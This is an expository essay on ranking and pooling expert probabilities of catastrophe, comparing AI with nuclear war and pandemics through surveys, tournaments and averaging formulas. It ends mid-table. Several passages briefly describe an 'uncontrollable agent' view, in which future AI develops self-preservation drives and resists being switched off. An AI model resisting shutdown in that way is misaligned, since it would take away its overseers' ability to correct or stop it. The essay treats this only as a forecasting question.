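The best-known comparison of AI with other hazards is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. In it, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and many others called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". People who put that risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% can both sign this, so pooling the signatories' views only means counting names. The organisers wanted to open up discussion and make it widely known that many experts were worried,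 and they would probably have collected far fewer names if the statement had included a percentage.

But "alongside" can mean several things. The signatories agreed only that AI risk and nuclear war both deserve priority. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) goes further, putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". A reader could take that to mean that AI is as likely as nuclear war to cause a catastrophe, or that an AI catastrophe would be as deadly.

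Some lists do not rank hazards at all. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) presents climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making and asteroids side by side. It includes asteroids but not pandemics, although Ord rates even natural pandemics a hundred times as dangerous as asteroids.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations try to reintroduce likelihood with a risk matrix, a table with frequency categories along one side and severity categories along the other. Each cell gives a priority such as "low", "medium" or "high".

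Krisper repeats an example that uses an American military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks arguably count as "frequent", but an ounce is a negligible spill and ten pounds is a marginal or critical one, so the standard's matrix gives the first leak "medium" priority and the second "high". Yet the first machine loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

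Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, shows that such reversals follow from the mathematics of the tables. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%. It can also do worse than chance when more severe hazards are less frequent.

A small matrix shows how ratings can reverse the order of expected harm. Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A hazard that is high on one scale gets "medium", and a hazard that is high on neither gets "low". A hazard with a frequency of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 gets "medium", and its expected harm is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. A hazard with a frequency of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 gets "low", but its expected harm is 0.14. If frequency and severity added up to 0.75 for every hazard on the list, as they do for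 these two, the matrix would put every pair with different ratings in the wrong order, and the organisation would do better to rank those pairs at random.

More severe catastrophes are often less likely, since larger asteroids and eruptions are rarer than small ones. The danger of misranking hazards is smaller when every event on the list is equally bad, as with extinction, because only likelihood then varies. But coarse categories would still group events with very different probabilities.

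### Why an order can't set a budget

A foundation that sees only experts' rankings can miss a disagreement about where its money would do the most good. Suppose two experts both rank AI above nuclear war, but one puts the risks at 2% for AI and 1% for nuclear war, while the other puts them at 10% and 0.01%. Suppose also that the two catastrophes would be equally bad, and that a dollar removes ten times as large a share of the nuclear risk as of the AI risk. By the budget formula, the first expert should think a dollar does five times as much good on nuclear war, while the second should think it does a hundred times as much good on AI.

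Cox likewise concludes that organisations can't allocate resources effectively using a matrix's categories. A ranking is enough if, with some luck, the same hazard comes first for probability, for the size of the loss and for the share of the risk that a dollar removes. That hazard is then the best place for the next dollar, whatever the figures are. When the three rankings disagree, somebody has to decide how much an advantage on one makes up for a disadvantage on another, and that takes at least rough numbers.

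### When the evidence supports only a rough order

Krisper would replace matrices with fully quantitative methods, in which analysts estimate a plausible range for every input and simulate the results. That works well for leaking fuel because analysts can weigh the fuel. A defender of rankings can reply that for AI the inputs would themselves be guesses, and a simulation would only make them look more scientific. Coarse categories discard information, but that does little harm when analysts have very little information to start with.

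This argument supports rough categories well, but it is weaker support for a complete ranking. Anyone who ranks AI above nuclear war by likelihood is claiming that its probability is higher, and that claim rests on the same thin evidence as the percentages. Suppose an expert thinks the AI risk could be anywhere from 0.01% to 30% and the nuclear risk anywhere from 0.01% to 3%. The ranges show that either risk could be the larger. If the expert just writes "AI first, nuclear war second", a reader can't tell that the expert was barely more confident in that order than in the reverse.

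The Forum's list has the same weakness. It ranks 33 risks without ties, but neighbouring risks differ by an average of only about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale.

Experts could avoid this by ranking only the pairs they feel sure about. They might put asteroids below both AI and nuclear war but leave those two unranked. The foundation would then know that likelihood was no reason to put asteroids first, and that the experts hadn't settled the order of the other two.

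## How much the pooling method decides the answer

When a foundation's experts state probabilities, somebody still has to combine them into "the experts' view". The usual formulas can give answers that differ by more than a factor of ten, so it is doubtful whether a divided group has a view at all until somebody picks a formula.

### Three kinds of average

Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% (invented figures). The arithmetic mean adds the n answers and divides by n:

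mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The arithmetic mean of the five answers is 15.2%. If the foundation believes that one of the five experts has the right probability, but has no idea which, it should be willing to bet at odds based on 15.2%. The mean's weakness is that high answers overwhelm low ones, as they did with the foundation's first three experts. Here the most worried expert alone contributes 10 of the 15.2 percentage points.

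The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order, or the point halfway between the two middle answers if n is even. Here it is 5%. It is easy to explain, because at least half the group is at or above it, and one extreme answer can't move it far. But it doesn't reflect how far the other answers are from the middle. It would still be 5% if the two experts with the lowest estimates had both said 4.9%.

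The geometric mean of odds works with odds, o = p / (1 − p), instead of probabilities:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

The five experts' odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1. Their product is about 0.00000013, and the fifth root of that is 0.042, which gives a pooled probability of 4.0%. This method averages odds by multiplying them because evidence also multiplies odds. A move from 1% to 0.1% can take as much evidence as a move from 1% to about 9%, so an average should give the two moves equal weight. The method's weakness is that one expert's tiny number can pull the pooled probability down sharply.

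| | The five original answers | Lowest answer cut to one in a million | Highest answer raised to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 15.2% | 15.2% | 25.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.0% | 1.0% | 14.4% |

One sceptic who writes "one in a million" instead of "one in a thousand" cuts the geometric figure to about a quarter. This is a problem because people can't tell those two probabilities apart by introspection. The graduates in Karger's experiment changed their answers by much more than a factor of a thousand when the researchers changed the examples and the answer format. The geometric mean of odds is therefore most sensitive to the digits that experts are least sure of.

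An answer of exactly 0% is worse, because it makes the whole product zero, so a survey team has to replace it with another number. If ten of a hundred respondents enter 0%, replacing each zero with 1% gives pooled odds about 2.5 times higher than replacing each with one in a million. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace says she suspects that many of the 0% and 1% answers to her survey stand for tiny fractions of a percent. She correctly points out that this makes no difference to the median and almost none to the mean, which is a good reason for her to report those two.

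The choice of pooling method matters to the foundation only if it changes a decision. All three averages of the original answers are above 1%, so if a programme is worth funding at any risk above 1%, the foundation would fund it whichever average it used. If a programme is worth funding only when the risk is above 10%, the foundation would fund it only if it used the mean.

Real disagreements about AI are at least as wide as the invented one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists eleven well-known people's published probabilities of "doom", from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, both computer scientists. Some of the figures are ranges or bounds. Using the midpoint of each range and treating each bound as exact gives a median of 20%, a geometric mean of odds of 36% and an arithmetic mean of 41%. Leaving out Yampolskiy lowers the geometric mean of odds to 21%, and leaving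 out LeCun instead raises it to 57%. Nobody should quote these averages, because the eleven are not a sample of any defined group and don't all mean the same thing by "doom". But the calculation shows how much one extreme answer can change the average of a small panel.

The pooling formula hardly matters when the answers are close together. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to one of the AI Impacts survey's extinction questions. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. Even if half the models had answered 3.5% and half 15.8%, the arithmetic mean would be 9.7% and the geometric mean of odds 7.6%. The models' agreement doesn't necessarily mean they are right, since they presumably learned from much of the same text.

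### Extremizing

Some forecasters go on to extremize the pooled figure, pushing it away from 50%. A common way is to raise the pooled odds to a power:

extremized odds = (pooled odds)^a, where a is greater than 1

With a = 1.5, the five experts' 4.0% becomes 0.9%, and with a = 2 it becomes about 0.2%. The idea is that each expert has only part of the evidence and is suitably cautious, so the group has grounds to be more confident than any one member.

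Choosing a is difficult because the right adjustment depends on the probabilities the experts held before seeing their evidence, as it did for the two experts at 5%. If these five had completely separate evidence and all started at even odds, a should be 5, and the pooled probability is about 1 in 7.5 million. If they all started at 1%, the same answers combine to about 93%.

No panel on AI has evidence that separate, so both results are exaggerated. For geopolitical questions, researchers can try different values of a on past forecasts and keep the one that would have done best. No such set of forecasts exists for extinction, so anyone who extremizes a pooled P(doom) has to use personal judgment to decide how far below the experts' average to go.

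### Why no formula has every good property

Statisticians and philosophers who study opinion pooling ask what properties a formula should have and which formulas have them. Two of these properties are each appealing, but no formula can have both.

With the arithmetic mean, the pooled answer can depend on whether the foundation averages before or after new evidence arrives, even when everyone agrees on what the evidence means. Suppose two experts answer 1% and 50%, and then an AI system does something alarming that both consider four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each should multiply their odds by four, which raises their answers to 3.9% and 80%, with an arithmetic mean of 42%. If the foundation had instead averaged the original answers to 25.5% and then multiplied the odds of that average by four, it would get 58%. The geometric mean of odds gives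 29% in either order.

The other property is that merging events before or after pooling gives the same result. Suppose one expert gives AI a 20% chance of causing extinction and pandemics 1%, and another gives AI 1% and pandemics 20%. Only one of the two can happen, so both experts put the chance of extinction from either at 21%. The arithmetic mean is 10.5% for each hazard, which adds up to 21%. The geometric mean of odds gives 4.8% for each hazard, which adds up to 9.6%, but pooling the experts' totals by the same method gives 21%. A foundation that announced 4.8% for each hazard and 21% for either would be open to a Dutch book, even though neither expert is.

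Pooling all three outcomes at once (AI, pandemic, neither) and rescaling them to add up to 100% can repair the sum. Each hazard then gets 5.1%. The total is now consistent at 10.2%, but it differs from the total the experts gave, which was the only thing they agreed on.

The median does no better overall. With an odd number of experts and a single yes-or-no event, it passes the test about new evidence, because the middle expert stays in the middle when everyone's odds rise by the same factor. But it fails the test about merging. If three experts give AI 9%, 1% and 1%, and pandemics 1%, 9% and 1%, the median is 1% for each hazard but 10% for the two together.

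The statistician Christian Genest proved in 1984 that this conflict is general. With three or more possible outcomes, the only formulas that handle both new evidence and merged events consistently are those that return one expert's probabilities unchanged, whatever the others' are. This result is related to Arrow's result about rankings, so switching from rankings to probabilities doesn't remove such limits.

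The choice of pooling method complicates the argument for numbers, which is that the same figures can be both pooled and compared. A team that follows one hazard for years as evidence arrives has reason to prefer the geometric mean of odds, while a team that lists many hazards in a table and adds up their probabilities has reason to prefer the arithmetic mean. The two teams could ask the same experts and publish different figures for AI without either making a mistake.

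### Is it 5% or 16%?

The most quoted pooled figure for AI comes from the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts, the research project that runs the survey, wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, which was everyone whose contact details it could find. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 15% responded, or 2,778 people. That rate is normal for so large a mailing, since one analysis of other surveys suggests about 10% for invitation lists of over 20,000 people.

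Each respondent got one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random. All three asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, but they differed in the cause or the period:

- "Future AI advances", with no time limit: median 5%.
- "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems", with no time limit: median 10%.
- "Future AI advances" within the next 100 years: median 5%.

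Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could end in disaster, so the second version's median should have been no higher than the first's, but it was twice as high. Different people answered each version, so the group was inconsistent even if no individual was. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the disaster easier to picture.

Kestin and Soares give a mean of 16.2% for the version with no mechanism and no time limit, which 1,321 people answered. The median was 5%. For the hundred-year version, *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives a mean of 14.4%. Changing the wording at most doubled the median, while switching from median to mean more than triples the result for the same answers. A journalist can truthfully report the average AI researcher's estimate of the chance of catastrophe as 5% or 16%, depending on which average they use.

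The gap between the median and the mean also shows that a large part of the profession was much more worried than the 5% median suggests. The half of the group at or below the median can't have averaged more than 5%, so the other half must have averaged at least 27% for the overall mean to reach 16.2%.

Grace and colleagues also found that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. A funder whose own threshold is near 10% may find these figures more useful than a pooled probability.

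Critics have mostly objected to the survey's questions rather than its averaging, and no choice of average would settle that dispute. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of respondents predicted 5% or more, which restates the median. Its objection is to how the survey framed its extinction questions. AI Impacts answers that half the respondents were asked about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction.

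The median does make the survey robust to people dropping out or skipping questions. AI Impacts calculated that if those people had been the least worried, the true medians would be the reported 47.5th and 45th percentiles, which are also 5%. The medians don't move because so many people gave the same round number. But that also makes the median poor at detecting change. AI Impacts' medians for outcomes of this kind were 5% in 2016, 5% or 10% in 2022, and 5% or 10% in 2023. Opinion could have shifted quite a lot over those seven years without moving them.

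AI Impacts has published the 2024 round as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its subtitle describes their expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

### How a choice of mean produced 1.6%

In 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable organisation, ran a contest for essays that might change its mind about AI. It had said that a 3% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI would be low enough to shift its priorities substantially. One entrant argued that the best estimate was about 1.6%, a figure that depended largely on the choice of average.

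The entrant started from a six-step argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Its steps include strong incentives to build powerful AI and difficulty aligning it with human aims, and they end with the permanent disempowerment of humanity. In a survey for the essay, 42 people gave a probability for each step. Multiplying the typical answers together gave 18.7%.

The entrant then simulated 5,000 possible worlds. For each world, a program picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers together. A single low answer makes the product small, and the other answers can't raise it, because no step can be more than 100% likely. So about half of the worlds had a risk below 3%, while about 5% had a risk of 50% or more. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of odds across all 5,000 worlds.

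That spread is interesting, but 1.6% is the wrong summary of it for anyone who has to place a bet. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, one with a 0.1% risk and one with a 30% risk. Someone who can't tell which world they are in faces a risk of about 15%, the average of the two. The geometric mean of odds gives 2%, and anyone who sold bets at that price would expect to lose money. When two experts disagree, there is a case for combining their odds, because their answers can be treated as two bodies of evidence. That case doesn't extend to simulated worlds, which are alternative possibilities, exactly one of which is real.

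The essay partly concedes this. It says that people could argue about whether 1.6% gives fair betting odds, and that the simple average of the simulated worlds is close to the Future Fund's own central estimate of 15%.

Picking each step's answer from a different respondent also ignores any correlation between one person's answers. Suppose one respondent gives 90% to both steps of a two-step argument and another gives 10% to both. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Mixing their answers at random gives 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, which average only 25%. If people who expect trouble at one step tend to expect it at the others, the simulation gives a lower average risk than the respondents' own answers imply.

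The whole effect also depends on catastrophe requiring every step in a single chain. If several routes lead to catastrophe, it could still happen through the others even when one has a low probability. The entrant says that the result needs specific assumptions about structure and covers only one kind of AI disaster.

These objections weaken the essay's headline figure more than its advice to funders, which is to spend less effort on the overall probability and more on finding out whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world. The survey results suggest looking at whether people would stop a misbehaving AI. The 14 respondents who called themselves experts put the chance of failure at about three in four, while the others put it at about even. The two groups roughly agreed on most of the other steps.

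### Weighting experts by their test scores

All the formulas so far give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk analysis, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well in a test. An analyst asks the panel about quantities whose true values the analyst knows, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, every expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. The analyst then scores each expert on two things.

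Calibration is whether the true values fall where the expert's ranges imply. With ten test questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should miss about once. If they miss six times or more, the chance of a well-calibrated expert doing so badly is about 1 in 7,000. Informativeness is how narrow the ranges are, since anyone can be calibrated by giving enormous ones. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration is too poor get no weight at all. The pooled answer is a weighted arithmetic mean:

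weighted mean = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, where the weights add up to 1

Suppose only the experts at 1% and 20% pass the test, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The pooled figure is then 5.75%, and the experts at 0.1%, 5% and 50% no longer affect it. Weighting experts this way is appealing because it replaces a choice between formulas based on taste with a measurement.

Weighting experts by their test scores requires test questions that resemble the real one. Volcanologists can answer questions about past eruptions before estimating the next. An AI panel could forecast next year's benchmark scores or spending on chips, but it's far from clear that someone who is good at this is also good at judging whether people will keep control of a system cleverer than they are. Kestin and Soares note that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad over a decade earlier than forecasters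 had predicted. A test that included that question would have favoured experts who expected fast progress, whether or not they were right about the danger.

The choice of test questions could even decide the result in advance. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that safety researchers knew the AI alignment literature better than the other experts but were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning. A test on machine learning might therefore give more weight to experts who are unworried about AI risk, and a test on alignment might do the reverse.

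Cooke's method is also hard to apply to P(doom) because it scores ranges for measurable quantities, while P(doom) is a single probability for an event that happens at most once. An analyst could instead ask experts about measurable quantities that would precede a catastrophe, but would then have to assume how those quantities lead to it.

### When experts hold rival models

Some risk analysts think that expert judgments shouldn't be pooled at all in certain cases. David Keith, writing about climate change in 1996, argued that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. If experts disagree because they believe in different models of how the world works, an average of their answers may describe a world that none of them believes in. Granger Morgan took a similar position in a 2014 review of expert elicitation. On this view, the analyst should work through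 the decision separately with each expert's judgments. If they all lead to the same action, the disagreement doesn't matter for that decision. If they lead to different actions, the decision-maker needs to know that, and a pooled figure would hide it.

Suppose half of a panel thinks AI will remain a tool that people can switch off, and puts the risk at 0.1%. The other half thinks it will become an agent that resists being switched off, and puts the risk at 50%. The mean is about 25%, although no one on the panel puts the risk near that figure. It also isn't an estimate of the risk from an AI partway between a tool and an agent.

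Field's survey suggests that this picture is plausible. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. They rated nine statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", without giving probabilities. People who thought that future AIs would be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI. People who thought that AIs would develop drives for self-preservation tended to be more concerned about catastrophe. Field calls these two world views "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

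The camps are less distinct than their labels suggest. Some of the correlations Field used to link beliefs are as weak as 0.25, and many people must have been somewhere in the middle. 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both. The safety researchers, who differed most from everyone else, were only 9% of the sample, or about ten people, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

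Even so, Field's survey shows the problem with weighting views by headcount. On a five-point scale where 3 is neutral and higher scores mean more agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The whole sample averaged 3.13, which is slight agreement. Giving the three groups equal weight would make the average 2.80, which is slight disagreement. Averaging a five-point scale is dubious, but the weighting would affect pooled probabilities in the same way. Academics supplied two-thirds of the answers because Field mostly wrote to people who had published conference papers, and that has no bearing on how large the risks are.

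*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, found a similar split. The academics were more sceptical than the researchers at the leading companies that automating AI research would set off explosive growth. On other questions, opinions are scattered rather than split into two camps. When Saeri and colleagues asked the experts on their panel for their top three concerns, no more than 27% listed any one risk.

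Declining to pool works well when some action looks good on both models. Research on whether AI systems resist being switched off is an example, because it is cheap and its results should eventually count against one camp's view. Declining to pool works less well when the foundation has to make an expensive choice this year, such as whether to campaign for a halt to AI development. The campaign is a waste on one model and urgent on the other, so the foundation can't decide just by looking at both.

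The foundation then has to decide how likely each model is to be right. If it gives the agent view a 30% chance and accepts each camp's estimate, the risk is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 0.1%, or about 15%. This is again an arithmetic mean, but the foundation chose the weights for reasons it can defend, rather than letting them depend on who answered an email.

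## What happens when one panel judges every hazard

A foundation that has settled on a 15% estimate for AI still needs figures for pandemics and nuclear war to compare it with. If those figures come from different specialists who answered different questions, the foundation can't trust the comparison. An obvious remedy is to ask the same people about every hazard, using the same definitions and dates.

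The best-known attempt is Karger's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The organisers recruited 80 experts in fields relevant to existential risk and 89 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions.

### The tournament's rules

Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams, saw one another's forecasts, argued about them, and wrote up the best case for the team's median and for higher and lower figures. The organisers gave prizes for good reasoning. They couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they also rewarded the participants who came closest to predicting the others' answers, a method called "reciprocal scoring". Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, cites some evidence that people who do well at this also make more accurate short-range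 forecasts. But the method can also reward people for predicting the group's opinion when it is wrong.

The definitions were the same for every hazard: the 10% threshold for a catastrophe, and a world population below 5,000 for extinction.

The procedure wasn't quite the same for every hazard, though. As Williams explains in the institute's account of the biological results, the organisers feared that a long discussion of how germs could kill everyone might produce dangerous ideas. So they asked those questions in separate surveys before and after the main tournament, with no discussion or written reasons.

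### Different thresholds, different rankings

These are the superforecasters' median probabilities for 2100, with the second figure also given as a share of the first:

| Hazard | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
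| Other natural hazards | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

Nuclear weapons are almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI is about five times as likely to cause extinction. Natural pathogens rank third for catastrophe but last for extinction. They are 20 times as likely as asteroids, volcanoes and the other natural hazards to kill a tenth of humanity, but less than half as likely to kill nearly everyone.

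According to Baum's formula, the order changes because some catastrophes are more likely than others to go on to kill almost everybody. The last column is only a rough guide to that chance, because one median divided by another needn't match any participant's own estimate. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people in the countries that fought it and leave survivors elsewhere. Some participants thought an AI catastrophe could also leave survivors, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to hunt them down. Others thought an AI might use up resources that everyone needs or make the whole planet uninhabitable.

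Counting expected deaths doesn't settle which hazard is worse, because the ranking depends on how many people a catastrophe short of extinction would kill. If it kills exactly 10% of eight billion people, the superforecasters' medians imply about 44 million expected deaths from AI and 37 million from nuclear weapons. If it kills 30%, the figures are about 72 million for AI and 100 million for nuclear weapons.

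The date matters too:

| Superforecasters' median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| AI catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| AI extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Nuclear weapons are ten times as likely as AI to cause human extinction by 2030, but AI is three times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause it by 2050. To know which hazard is more likely to end humanity, a funder therefore has to choose a deadline as well as a threshold.

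Rankings without probabilities have the same problem. In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* published a study of 17 threats to health this century. McIntyre's *AI Leads List Of Threats To End Humanity By 2100* (2026) reports that climate change, armed conflict and pandemics top the list, but that the commission names malicious use of AI and nuclear conflict as the threats that carry a risk of extinction. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) quotes the judgment that both remain unlikely. McIntyre's headline puts AI first, although AI isn't in the list's top three.

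### Superforecasters and specialists

The tournament's AI experts were much more worried about AI than the superforecasters were. Their median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12%, about six times the superforecasters' median, and their median for extinction caused by AI was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters'.

Their 12% for AI and the superforecasters' 4% for nuclear weapons don't show that AI ranks first at both thresholds, because the two figures come from different groups. Using a single panel was supposed to prevent such comparisons.

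The same thing happens if each hazard's specialists supply its figure. For extinction by 2100, the AI experts gave 3% and the biological experts gave 1.01% for natural and engineered pathogens together. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quotes 0.55% as the nuclear specialists' median. These figures put pathogens second and nuclear war third, as in Ord's table. The superforecasters instead thought nuclear war was about six times as likely as pathogens to cause extinction. Williams writes that every group in the tournament, including the specialists, considered biological risk the least likely of the three to cause extinction, which is hard to reconcile with the specialists' own medians.

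Four months of argument did little to bring the two sides together. Karger and colleagues write that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if they had looked for evidence to confirm their views on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

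Some of the gap may also come from who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and the organisers had recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk. One reader of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, while only 19% of the superforecasters did, and suspected that experts who agreed to spend months debating existential risk were unusually open to strange ideas.

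Participants with the best reciprocal scores were less worried. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction by AI, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave 0.24%. Hadshar is cautious about preferring these figures. The superforecasters beat the experts at this task because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on short-run questions, so that accuracy doesn't settle which group to trust either.

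### People who fear one hazard fear the others

Participants who gave higher figures for AI also tended to give higher figures for biological risks and nuclear weapons, so part of each answer seems to reflect the person more than the hazard. Some people may think civilisation is fragile in general, and some may use small percentages more readily than others.

A simple way to picture this is to treat each answer as a product:

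answer = person's general level of worry × person's view of that hazard

Suppose one participant gives 10% for AI and 1% for nuclear war, and another gives 0.1% and 0.01%. Their figures differ by a factor of 100, but both think AI is ten times as risky as nuclear war. If the first participant becomes generally less gloomy and divides every answer by five, the order of the hazards and the ratios between them stay the same. The order can change only if the participant changes their mind about a particular hazard.

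For the college graduates who answered in both percentages and "1 in X", the median estimates for AI and for all causes were both more than half a million times lower in the "1 in X" format. Yet the median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in percentages and 50% in "1 in X". We can learn almost nothing from this survey about the level of risk, but the comparison between AI and all causes barely changed with the format.

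Readers can check how far this goes in the tournament's published data. The figures below combine superforecasters and experts, leave out answers of exactly zero, and cover extinction from 2023 to 2100. Nine-tenths of the remaining answers fall between the two outer columns.

| Cause of extinction | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | 95th divided by 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.0001% | 1.0% | 37% | about 390,000 |
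| Nuclear weapons | 0.0007% | 0.1% | 4% | about 5,600 |
| Natural hazards other than disease | 0.000015% | 0.005% | 1% | about 66,000 |

If people differed only in their general level of worry, the last column would be the same for every hazard. It is about 70 times larger for AI than for nuclear weapons, so much of the disagreement about AI is specific to AI. The median estimate for AI is ten times the one for nuclear weapons, but the 5th percentile estimate is lower for AI, so some of the least worried participants probably consider nuclear weapons the more likely cause.

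The choice of pooling method affects the panel's ranking of hazards less than its estimates. The combined estimate of AI's annual risk is about 0.12% with an arithmetic mean, 0.013% with a median and 0.005% with a geometric mean, a 22-fold difference. Under all three methods, AI ranks first, nuclear weapons second and natural hazards last, and AI is between six and ten times as risky as nuclear weapons. A foundation could therefore use the ranking without deciding how to pool the panel's answers.

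Ord and the superforecasters rank AI, nuclear and natural risks in the same order. Hadshar writes that they agree on the ratios between these risks, but Ord's figure for AI is 100 times his figure for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' figure for AI is only about five times theirs for nuclear war. Nuclear work therefore needs a far smaller advantage per dollar on the superforecasters' figures than on Ord's to be the better use of money.

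The organisers also asked participants directly how they would divide three resources among the risks: an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on catastrophic risks. AI received the largest share in every case but one. The exception was in the survey after the tournament, when superforecasters gave nuclear risk the largest share of the $50 billion and AI the second largest. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI risk should get less money than nuclear risk overall but was underfunded at the time, which fits the budget formula.

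### AI's share of the total risk

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who regularly make forecasts about AI. In the panel's ninth survey (Wave 9, 19 May to 10 June 2026), the organisers compared AI with other risks by asking about global catastrophes, using the tournament's 10% threshold. They also asked participants to assume a particular speed of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

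The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe in each scenario. The last row comes from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) and is not conditional on AI progress.

| Assumption about AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
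| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

These figures are reasonably consistent. According to *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier account of the panel, the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. That scenario would then contribute 2.3 percentage points (0.23 × 10%) of the 5% risk for 2100, so the risk in all other scenarios must average about 3.5%, between the slow and rapid figures.

Different assumptions about AI progress also explain part of the tournament's disagreement. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave a median of 0.225% for extinction by AI before 2100, and AI experts gave 2%, nine times as much. When both groups assumed that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070, the medians rose to 1% and 6%, a sixfold gap, so most of the difference remained.

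The definition of a catastrophe didn't change between 2022 and 2026, so the AI experts' medians for 2100 can be compared. The median was 12% in the tournament and 5% in Wave 9. This difference doesn't mean AI experts became less worried, because the two panels were made up differently. The tournament's figure comes from about 30 people, some of whom the organisers had found through groups concerned with existential risk, and the newer panel is larger and broader.

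Wave 9 also included a question with a far lower threshold, the probability of an AI-driven event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this 62%, compared with 2% for an AI catastrophe by the same date. Superforecasters gave it 70% and the general public 35%. The choice of threshold can therefore change which group appears most worried, as well as which hazard ranks first.

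If progress is rapid, the median expert in Wave 9 gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause. The institute also divided each expert's AI figure by their figure for any cause. The median of those shares is 67% if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

The 67% looks like 10 divided by 15, but medians don't have to work out that way. Three invented experts could have the same two medians and a very different typical share:

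| Expert | AI | Any cause | AI's share |
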